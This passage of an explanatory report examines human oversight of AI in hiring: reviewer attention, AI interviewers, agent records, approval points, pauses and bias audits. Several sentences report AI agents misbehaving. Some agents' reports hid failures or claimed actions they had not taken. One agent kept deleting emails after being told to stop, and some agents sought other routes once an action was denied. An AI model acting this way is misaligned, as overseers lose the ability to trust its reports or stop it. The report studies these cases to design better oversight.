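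Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, and followed the advice more often. They were also less accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When Dell'Acqua counted decisions simply as right or wrong, they were still less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a more accurate AI reduces attention than that it makes decisions worse. Recruiters with any of the three AIs did better on average than those with none, and those with the perfect AI did best.

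Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's advantage. They departed from the AI's advice more often, which helped when the advice was often wrong but made them less accurate than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was perfect.

### Rarer errors and stronger models

Even a reviewer who stays attentive has more trouble when errors are rare. Suppose an improved system gives 97 of the 100 places to suitable people. The same reviewer, who still flags 60 percent of unsuitable people and 10 percent of suitable ones, now flags about 2 of the 3 unsuitable people and 10 of the 97 suitable ones. Most of her flags are wrong, whereas 18 out of 25 were right with the old system. If the employer removed everyone she flagged and refilled their places as before, the number of suitable people with places would fall from 97 to about 92.

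A sensible reviewer would raise her threshold for rejecting a place when errors are rarer. With 30 errors among 100 places, her usual threshold is close to the one that produces the fewest wrong calls. With 3 errors, the threshold that produces the fewest wrong calls is so strict that she would approve nearly everything and catch only about 7 percent of the errors. This estimate assumes that her impressions of suitable and unsuitable people follow bell curves of equal width.

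People's attention also fades. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research on human monitoring in which people became worse at detecting a signal as it became rarer and as they spent longer watching for it.

None of these experiments used one of the stronger models of 2026 as the adviser, so it is unclear how much such models change this. Wilson and colleagues simulated the advice, the Joint Research Centre used a simple statistical model, and Dell'Acqua used algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes, which may matter more to applicants than whether a reviewer catches the rest, but the signal-detection arithmetic still applies to the remaining mistakes.

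Recent work on other AI agents suggests that human reviewers may miss mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. The same paper reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. A deployer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone how much human review a system will need.

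Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or trusted the AI. Some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked, but others did not notice at the time that their attention had slipped. Language models also write reasons for their recommendations, and Zhao and Wei warn that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. A reviewer may find it harder to question a fluent paragraph about why an applicant is unsuitable than a score of 62.

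### Does requiring a human reviewer protect applicants?

Many rules, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, rely on human reviewers. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

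Green thinks such rules can do harm as well as fail to help, because they can legitimise a flawed system. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article in which he warns policymakers and companies against looking to human involvement for a "regulatory fix". Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

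The European Data Protection Supervisor says that adding a human should not be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

One reply is that these are faults of badly designed oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts that people often rely too much on machines, but points to cases in which operators caught errors. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise the 2024 paper's conditions for effective oversight in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*: an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions, which fatigue can weaken, and the motivation to do the job properly. Training, more time, an independent first judgment and accountability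 might help to meet these conditions, but the evidence for these measures is uneven.

Training has the least encouraging results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the benefits of training as inconsistent. The implicit association test produced only a trend, and previous hiring experience did not protect Wilson and colleagues' participants from biased advice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised on 12 applications, 8 of them with their AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. Those with the better AI were still less attentive afterwards.

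The case for giving reviewers more time is stronger. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters first see a list of candidates recommended by AI, which they can work through or skip before searching the database themselves. The study measured fairness by gender balance. Recruiters working without the list made fairer selections than the AI alone, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. Recruiters who used the list and then did their own search made the fairest selections.

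This is the best evidence here that people can improve on a system's output in real work, but it has limits. The recruiters chose when to use the list, so searches with and without it may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters probably did not improve the balance by noticing a gender gap and correcting it. A balanced list may still leave out suitable people.

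Reviewers also need to spend their time well. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark incorrectly.

An independent first judgment means the reviewer records her opinion before seeing the AI's, so that the AI's score cannot become her starting point. The idea is plausible, but none of these experiments compared reviewers who judged each candidate first with reviewers who saw the advice first. At Jobindex, the fairest lists came when recruiters saw the AI's suggestions first and then did their own search. Judging first keeps the AI's bias out of that judgment but does not remove the reviewer's own. The Joint Research Centre's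 professionals stated their general preferences in advance, and many then chose in line with them.

Dell'Acqua and the Joint Research Centre both paid people for good choices, and the problems appeared anyway. But a small payment is a weaker form of accountability than having to defend a decision to a manager or an applicant, which neither experiment tested. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals and found that these reviewers put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Holding such reviewers to account would make selection fairer only if their employers wanted fairer selection.

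The Jobindex results suggest that Green's doubts about human ability don't apply to every kind of review. His objection to the rules is harder to answer, because a law or company policy can require a reviewer without anyone checking whether she catches mistakes. An employer that interviews a random sample of 90 rejected applicants could check this at little extra cost by having the reviewer judge their files first. If the interviews identify 13 suitable people and she had flagged 8 of them, her hit rate is probably between 35 and 80 percent. The range is wide, but someone overturning 10 percent of the rejections at random would have flagged only one or two of the 13.

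## Which parts of a selection decision should people keep?

An employer that knows how well its reviewer catches mistakes still has to decide which parts of a selection decision she should review. Any selection involves setting criteria, gathering information about each applicant, judging that information and telling people the result. AI can take over any of these steps, and the errors people can catch depend on which ones it takes over.

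### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose that in the round with 1,000 applicants and 100 places, an application takes three minutes to read and the transcript of a ten-minute interview takes another six.

| Division of work | What people review | Hours | Errors they can catch |
|---|---|---:|---|
| AI recommends, a person decides | All 1,000 applications | 50 | Wrong data and poor predictions in any case |
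| AI gathers information, a person judges | 1,000 applications and transcripts | 150 | Garbled or broken-off interviews |
| AI may advance people, only a person may reject | 900 proposed rejections | 45 | Suitable people about to be turned away |
| AI decides, people review a sample | 90 rejections | 4.5 | Faults that affect many applicants |

When the AI recommends and a person decides, the person can correct a misread date, question a doubtful prediction or notice a criterion the job doesn't need. The reviewer who flags 60 percent of the system's mistakes and 10 percent of its correct decisions raises the number of suitable people hired from 70 to about 76, so each extra suitable hire takes eight or nine hours of reading. The gain will be smaller if the system's advice sways her, as AI advice swayed people in the hiring experiments. If she reads only the 100 recommended applications, she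 needs five hours, but she never sees the 130 suitable people the system left out.

When the AI only gathers information, it gives no opinion of the applicant that could sway the reviewer. She can spot a call that broke off and ask for a new one, but she can't know what an applicant would have said to a question the AI failed to ask. This arrangement takes the most reviewing time of the four. It still takes less staff time than having people hold 1,000 interviews of 10 to 20 minutes, which would take 167 to 333 hours before anyone read an application.

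The rule that only a person may reject an applicant protects suitable people whom nobody would otherwise look at. The same reviewer would read the 900 proposed rejections and pass 78 suitable people and 77 unsuitable ones to the next stage. With the system's 100 choices, that makes 255 people, 148 of them suitable. This works well if the next stage is an interview with room for 255. But if the system is filling the final 100 places, its choices have already taken all of them, and nobody has checked the 30 that went to unsuitable people. The rule also saves little time in a competitive round, because a person must still review the nine out of ten decisions that are rejections.

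If the AI decides and the reviewer reads a sample of 90 rejections, she will find about 8 of the 13 suitable people in it. She will never see the other 117. A sample is better at revealing faults that affect many people. Suppose the system reads a blank right-to-work field as a "no" for 20 of the 900. The chance that at least one of the 20 is in the sample is about

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

Once the employer has found one case of a fault, she can search for the others. But a fault that affects only three people has a 73 percent chance of not appearing in the sample. She also needs to hold back the rejections until she has finished checking, or the places may be filled.

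*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes giving agents work that scales well, that people can reverse and whose errors they can inspect. A recorded interview fits this description, since a recruiter can replay it and the applicant can take it again. A rejection is harder to reverse or check for errors, because the place soon goes to someone else and the employer never sees how the applicant would have done.

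### When AI held the interviews

The largest test of using AI to gather information about applicants took place in the Philippines, where the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions hires customer-service staff for American and European companies. The firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026, *Voice AI in Firms*).

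The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Everyone who finished the interview then took a language and reasoning test. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer, even when the AI had conducted the interview.

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and more were still employed a month later, with both figures up 18 percent according to Zhao and Wei. An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), gives the underlying rates, which put the gain in retention slightly lower, at 17 percent:

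| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more job offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed there after a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be lower quality.

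One explanation is that the AI covered more of the interview guide. It covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. The 2026 version emphasises consistency, because when many recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the recruiters.

Another possibility is that recruiters were more lenient towards people they had not interviewed themselves. They gave the AI interviews higher marks, but they also relied on those marks less and on the language test more. If they had simply lowered their standards, the extra recruits should have been worse, and there is no sign of that in the figures. Among people who started work, 82 percent in both groups were still there a month later. The AI interviews led to more people starting work, but not to recruits who stayed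 longer.

The 2026 version also finds no decline in productivity, but Zhao and Wei point out that the firm had performance records for only some of its hires. The firm played no part in the analysis. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to it after the study.

The AI had technical failures in 7 percent of its interviews, and in another 5 percent the applicant refused to talk to it. The comparison includes these people, so the gains came despite the failures, but they don't help an applicant whose call crashed. At the same rates, an employer with 1,000 applicants would need people to spend 20 to 40 hours redoing about 120 interviews.

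Reviewing also became a bottleneck. Among people hired remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. These figures include waiting time, so they do not measure how long each review took. After an AI interview, a recruiter has to find time to go through the recording, without having heard the applicant's answers already. The AI reached applicants sooner, but the median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with AI and 19 without.

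The AI made no selection decisions in the experiment, so the results do not show what would happen if it did. They also provide little evidence about competition for a fixed number of places. The firm had a steady demand for staff, so its recruiters could make an offer to anyone above a certain standard. An employer with 100 places cannot make 12 percent more offers when interviews go well. Better interviews would help that employer only by filling the same 100 places with more suitable people, which the experiment did not measure. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's view that voice AI in its current form probably suits structured jobs with many applicants.

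### Who judges better?

To find out whether people should keep the judging as well, researchers need people and AI to judge the same applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment run from Monash University in Australia. They advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews, nearly all of which the applicants had recorded alone. The recruiters watched or listened to the answers and the AI read only transcripts, but both used the same scoring scheme.

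About a year after the applications, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see which applicants had a new job or role, which had moved from unemployment into work, and how senior each person was. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting these outcomes. Shortlists based on the AI's scores also had a higher share of women, by over 10 percentage points, and of people from underrepresented racial minorities, by over 7 points.

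The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer affected how they scored the later ones. They also gave most people similar marks, which makes it harder to tell applicants apart. The AI tool had learned from more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Part of its advantage may therefore come from averaging many human judgements, which reduces the effect of any one rater's tiredness.

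This is good evidence that AI can score a standard interview better than a single recruiter. It is weaker evidence about who would do the job well, because finding work elsewhere depends on other employers' judgments. The tool is also part of a platform that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies were using. If some of the later employers used the same tool, its scores would partly predict its own decisions.

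Earlier research on managers who override a test supports the same conclusion. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. People hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired without it. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more overrides hired people who left sooner. Their hires should have been the best if managers overrode the test because they had useful information that it missed.

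That result is an average, so it can hide good overrides. Imagine a manager who overrides the test 20 times. In five cases she knows a fact that the test lacks, such as that a fire alarm interrupted the applicant, and she is right each time. In the other 15 she follows a hunch and is wrong 12 times. Banning all her overrides would prevent 12 mistakes but lose 8 good decisions. Allowing only those for which she can name the missing fact would prevent the same 12 mistakes and lose only 3 good decisions.

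Much depends on whether the manager has such facts. The recruiters in *Hiring as Exploration* showed no sign of having any, but they had never met the applicants. A manager who has worked with an applicant, or a grant officer who knows that a laboratory has closed, may know something decisive. Length of stay is also a narrow measure of a good hire, and it suits a call centre with high turnover much better than a research post.

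People may add something to a selection even without private knowledge. Kaya and Bogers found that lists at the Danish job portal Jobindex were fairest when recruiters combined the AI's suggestions with their own search. On average, recruiters there viewed 106 CVs per job and contacted 23 people, so they were doing much more than approving a list.

Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so a fairer list may or may not have led to better or fairer hiring. Still, the result suggests that when AI recommends and a person decides, it would be useful for the person to spend part of her time looking outside the recommended list, where she might find people the system missed.

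### Effects on who applies

The division of work between people and AI can also change who applies. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) tested this in an online experiment, reported in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, a discussion paper from the labour-economics network IZA. Participants wrote a job application and decided whether to submit it under four types of evaluator: a person, a person advised by ChatGPT, ChatGPT advised by a person, or ChatGPT alone. Successful applicants earned more, while those who did not submit an application received a guaranteed payment.

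Replacing a human evaluator with ChatGPT reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 points among men. Combining ChatGPT with a human evaluator also discouraged some people from applying. People who disliked competition accounted for most of the effect. Women in this group applied least often, although ChatGPT rated their applications higher than those of any other group. The experiment measured willingness to apply, so it cannot show which arrangement makes the best decisions.

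In the Monash experiment, the format of the interview affected completion far more than who evaluated it. When Avery and colleagues asked applicants only to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Among those invited to a live online interview, 68 percent completed it, although only 94 people were invited. Just 40 percent completed a recorded interview, in which applicants answer questions alone on a website. Telling people that AI would evaluate the recording lowered completion by about 3 more points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

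An employer that sent all 1,000 applicants a recorded interview could lose more suitable people to dropout than to the system's errors. In the Monash experiment, the best-qualified applicants dropped out about as often as the others. If the same were true of suitable people here, only 80 of the 200 would finish the recorded interview, too few to fill the 100 places. With live interviews, 136 would remain.

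A conversation with an AI seems to put off fewer people than a recording does. When PSG let applicants choose, 78 percent of those who made a choice picked the AI, perhaps because it was available immediately. They also knew that a human would make the decision.

### Is a person owed a human decision?

People who want to limit overrides can argue from fairness as well as accuracy. A bad override usually takes a place from a suitable person. If she loses it because a recruiter was tired or liked someone else's first answer, she has been treated arbitrarily, even though a human was responsible. She would have good reason to prefer the score and to ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

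*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on using AI to distribute humanitarian aid, takes the opposing view. It lets a system build a queue for human review, but the system "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak accepts fast automation where a mistake would cause a wasted trip, but not where it would deprive someone of aid. He wants the final decision to stay with a human whom the affected person can ask "why?", and this argument does not depend on people being more accurate.

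The case for a right to a human decision is that people whose livelihoods are at stake should be able to raise unanticipated reasons with someone who can understand them, answer for the decision and change it. More accurate scoring doesn't give them that. Many defendants would object to a verdict by formula, even one that was right more often than juries, because they want someone to hear their case.

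The right to a human decision is harder to honour when places are scarce than it is in a courtroom. If the system would give 70 of 100 places to suitable people and human decision-makers would give them only 60, ten suitable applicants would lose their places so that everyone could have a human decision, which those ten may not have wanted. Putting applicants in a queue for human review does not avoid the problem, because the places may run out before the reviewer reaches the end, and the people still waiting would get nothing even though nobody had rejected them. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each file may also not be giving applicants the hearing that the right is supposed to guarantee.

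Applicants seem to value human involvement. Zhao and Wei describe two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which people thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. This finding does not show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fairer.

The compromise of letting each applicant choose between a human and an AI interviewer has its own drawbacks. At PSG, applicants who chose a human had higher test scores on average than those who chose the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which draws on Jabarian's partnership with the same firm, reports that choice helped employers and highly skilled applicants but put less experienced applicants at a disadvantage.

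People who care most about accuracy can agree on a good deal with people who believe in a right to a human decision, because a reviewer can hear an applicant out, correct the applicant's record and reconsider the case without being free to replace a score with a hunch. They differ over what should happen when the reviewer has done all this, has learned nothing new and still disagrees with the system. Those who put accuracy first would have the reviewer follow the score, at least where the employer has tested it against results, while the others would object that a human hasn't made the decision if the reviewer has to follow the score.

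How much this disagreement matters depends on the kind of selection. A call centre that hires thousands of people a year can test a score properly, and letting people override the score freely could lead it to reject many suitable applicants. A foundation choosing among 20 proposals has too few results to test a score on. Even at half an hour each, it can read them all in ten hours, so it has little reason to stop letting people decide.

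## What does a person need in order to oversee an agent that acts in many steps?

No matter which parts of a selection an employer leaves to people, an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at a result. The person overseeing it has to know what it did with every candidate it found, including those she was never shown. She also needs a chance to stop it before it does something the employer can't undo.

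### One search, from the brief to the rejections

Suppose an employer asks an agent to find candidates for five payroll jobs. The hiring manager's brief says experience with the company's payroll software "would be a plus", but the agent treats this as a requirement.

| Step | What the agent does | Can the employer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Sets the criteria, with the software as a requirement | Yes |
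| Search | Finds 800 profiles | Yes, by searching again |
| Filter | Drops 600 people, 240 of them only for lacking the software | Yes, while the jobs are open and their names are on record |
| Outreach | Writes to the other 200 | No, it can only send a correction |
| Interviews | Interviews the 80 who reply | Partly, but a repeat costs candidates more time |
| Ranking | Puts ten people on a shortlist | Yes |
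| Rejections | Emails the other 70 | Rarely, because people take other jobs |

The mistake is easiest to see at the start, when it is one word in a list of criteria. Once the agent has dropped the 240, the mistake is visible only in the list of dropped people, which nobody has much reason to open. All ten candidates on the shortlist know the software, which makes the list look better, and the manager can check each of them without finding anything wrong.

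Much like the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed, the manager will still feel that she made the decision, because she picks the five people to hire.

A search can miss people even when the criteria are right. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) describes TalentScout, an agent that asks about unstated requirements before it searches. For one request, TalentScout found 46 people and a general web agent found five, none of them among the 46. One request isn't enough to tell which agent is better, but a recruiter who saw only one of these lists wouldn't have known about the people on the other.

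Early mistakes cause the same trouble in software projects. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, describes how an agent from the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No later step caught the error, and more than 170 applications were released with it.

### What the record must hold

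Six months later, one of the 240 asks why she never heard about the job. To answer her, a reviewer has to follow one person through the whole search, which takes a record of:

- the manager's brief, the instructions to the agent and the criteria it derived from them, word for word;
- the data the agent saw about her, as they stood on that day, because she may have updated her profile since;
- everyone the search returned, with the step and the rule that removed each person;
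- all messages and interviews, including calls that failed;
- the version of the model, its settings and the software around it;
- every change a person made, with a name, a time and a reason.

With the first item, the reviewer can compare "would be a plus" with "required" and see the error in seconds. The last item keeps people from mistaking a manager's decision for the agent's, or the agent's for a manager's.

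The record also has to include what the agent had learned by the time it made a choice, because the model's version alone may not explain that choice. According to ERE Weekly, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant adapts to each recruiter's preferences over time, and a recruiter can name a "perfect" candidate for it to match. The same brief could therefore produce a different list a month later.

The overseer also needs a record that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a web agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. An employer should therefore get the list of messages an agent sent from the email system, not from the agent.

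A complete record intrudes on privacy because it holds data about 600 people who never applied for anything. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works, none of which directly evaluated privacy. The employer can reduce the intrusion by restricting who may open the record and deleting it after the deadline for complaints.

### Why the agent's own explanation is not proof

Asking the agent why it dropped her would be quicker, but its answer may not give the real reason. A language model answers by writing text that fits the question and the information it has. If a filter removed someone before the model read her profile, the model might still write "limited experience with large payrolls". That could be true of her without being the reason she was dropped.

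Some products routinely give reasons for their recommendations. HR Brew reports that LinkedIn's agent names the skills and competencies behind a recommendation. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and their reports concealed failures. The paper suggests checking an agent's summaries against the raw logs.

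A rerun gives better evidence. The employer can add the software experience to the saved data, change nothing else and repeat the step with the same version. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the employer should run the step several times with the experience and several times without it. If the woman gets through in 19 of 20 runs with the experience and in only one of 20 without it, the software requirement almost certainly decided her case.

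The written explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. If one claim is that she has never managed a large payroll, the reviewer can check it against her profile.

### What people check, and what they miss

The main 2026 studies of people overseeing multi-step agents used software and web tasks. None of their participants made decisions about job applicants, so recruiters might do better or worse.

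Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who used a web agent that displays its steps and screenshots. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. A recruiting agent that guessed at a missing qualification would make the same kind of error.

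The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays were used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The payroll search would look reasonable too, because it consists of searching, filtering, interviewing and ranking.

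For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full record. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77 percent compared with 73), and participants who missed an error were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

In the payroll search, a line saying "assumed that software experience is required" would give the manager what she needs. A green tick beside "all candidates know the software" would make the mistaken requirement look right to her. The researchers also prepared these displays by hand, and an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't recognised.

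Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked code in which the researchers had planted errors. They fixed 28 of 71 errors that automatic checks did not reveal. They were usually confident even when they missed an error, so the time they spent was a better indication of whether they had found it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

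Better programmers found more of the errors, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true in hiring, an overseer needs expertise in recruitment more than experience with agents. This is worrying because Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters who rely on AI, especially junior ones, are losing their expertise.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. These numbers are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

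Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents at work. The developers focused on setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, and on reviewing the result. Many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, although the two may not match.

Some of these developers reviewed everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. The payroll employer has the same problem when it fixes the criterion and repeats the search. The new list may include the 240 people who were missing but leave out others, so the reviewer needs to see how the two lists differ.

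### Approval before the steps that matter

The obvious control is to make the agent ask for approval before each action that affects someone. In the payroll search, that means 600 requests to drop someone, 200 to send a message, 80 to hold an interview and 70 to reject a candidate, or 950 in all. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 47.5 hours. A reviewer who had to finish in an eight-hour day would have about 30 seconds for each.

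People can be much quicker than that. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action spent about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per action, and let through 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. The figure was 32 percent when the mildest of these, a call to confirm a flight, was excluded.

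At eight seconds each, the 950 requests would take about two hours, and the reviewer would learn very little about anyone. The reviewer would also get tired, which Yan's participants hardly did in two and a half minutes.

Evidence on longer use comes from programmers. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Over time, 52 percent approved a larger share of the code and 28 percent approved a smaller share. Better code could explain part of the increase, but practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

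Other users stop requiring approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

The payroll employer would do better with a few approvals that each get proper attention:

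| What the reviewer checks | Time |
|---|---:|
| The criteria, before the search | 20 minutes |
| 30 of the 600 dropped people, chosen at random, before any messages go out | 90 minutes |
| The message and the list of recipients | 10 minutes |
| All 70 proposed rejections | 210 minutes |

This takes five and a half hours. If the reviewer overlooks the software requirement in the criteria, she can still notice it in the sample, where about 12 of the 30 will appear only because of that requirement.

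The person overseeing the agent also needs requests worded so that she knows what she is agreeing to. For example, the agent could write "Email rejections to 70 people; you cannot recall them" instead of "Run batch 14." *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user can recover from the action.

Rules set in advance could reduce the number of requests further, but only if they allow or forbid actions outright. Another group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of this group joined later, outside the random assignment, so the comparison with the others is less reliable. Still, a rule such as "never contact a candidate's current employer" protects people without relying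 on anyone's attention.

### Delays, limits and a pause that works

Holding rejections for, say, five working days gives the reviewer time to read them, but the employer must also decide what happens if she doesn't. If the emails then go out automatically, the delay doesn't protect candidates in weeks when she is too busy to review them. If the emails wait for her, 70 people are left without an answer, so the system should alert a second person and tell candidates that the decision is still open.

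Limiting how many actions an agent can take before a person checks the results reduces the harm from mistakes that nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent has 200 people to write to, but may write to only 20 before someone reads the first replies. If the message gives the wrong salary, the employer has to send 20 corrections instead of 200.

The employer also needs a way to pause the agent without harming candidates. During a pause, no messages or rejections should go out, applications should stay open, and deadlines should be extended. An interview that the pause interrupts must not be recorded as a withdrawal, because the pause would then remove the candidate from consideration.

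An instruction to stop may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that in 17 of 42 incidents, an agent's actions or their effects continued after users tried to intervene. Because these incidents are all failures, they can't show how often stopping works. But they are a good reason to build the pause into the email system and the applicant database, which can block the agent's requests even if it ignores an instruction to stop.

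Denying an agent permission for one action may not stop it either, since *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents then look for another way to finish the task. The block should therefore cover the outcome, here any message to a candidate, and not just one tool for sending it.

Some cases need a person straight away, for example when a candidate asks for one, two records contradict each other or a call keeps failing. The agent should pass these to a named person with a deputy and a deadline, rather than to a shared inbox, where everyone can easily assume that somebody else has replied.

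### Three layers of oversight

No single overseer can do all this. Gaube and colleagues divide the work into three layers. In their video-interview example, the hiring manager, the technician and the compliance officer each handle one layer.

In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. When the hiring manager sets aside a score, she also reports the problem to the other two layers.

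Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and changes the system or how people use it. For example, the technician compares scores between groups of applicants and can warn the hiring manager not to trust the scores.

Compliance oversight enforces the organisation's legal and contractual duties. If a reported problem turns out to be unfair to a group, the compliance officer can also propose a fix.

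In the payroll search, the real-time overseer would approve the messages and rejections. The systemic overseer would notice that a single rule had removed 240 people. The compliance overseer would check that the employer keeps the record and that someone answers the woman who asked about the job. The systemic overseer should also test the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors to see whether an overseer catches them, moving people between tasks before their attention fades, and choosing overseers who gain nothing from a quick approval. The planted errors would have to be removed before any decision took effect.

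All three overseers in the example from Gaube and colleagues are told to use their discretion, but not how many transcription errors are too many. The hiring manager can set aside one score but has no stated power to stop the system, so she depends on colleagues who may take days to see a pattern. The "stop-the-line" authority that the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends would give her that power.

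Gaube and colleagues also warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several models or agents interact. A recruiting agent can drop 600 people faster than anyone can read one profile, so watching it live would achieve little. The agent has to wait at the approval points, and delaying the rejections also gives the technician and the compliance officer time to act while the jobs are still open.

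## How do audits find errors that no single case reveals?

A recruiter can read 40 rejected applications, find every rejection reasonable and still miss that the system turns away far more people from one group than from another. An auditor has to compare many cases to find that kind of error.

### The impact ratio

Auditors usually start with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for 100 places, and the system selects 60 from A and 40 from B. The selection rates are 12 and 8 percent, so the impact ratio for group B is 8/12, or 0.67.

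The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb in the 1978 guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law against job discrimination. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage. An employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is valid for the job.

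The ratio takes no account of chance, so auditors also calculate

*z* = (difference between the two rates) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

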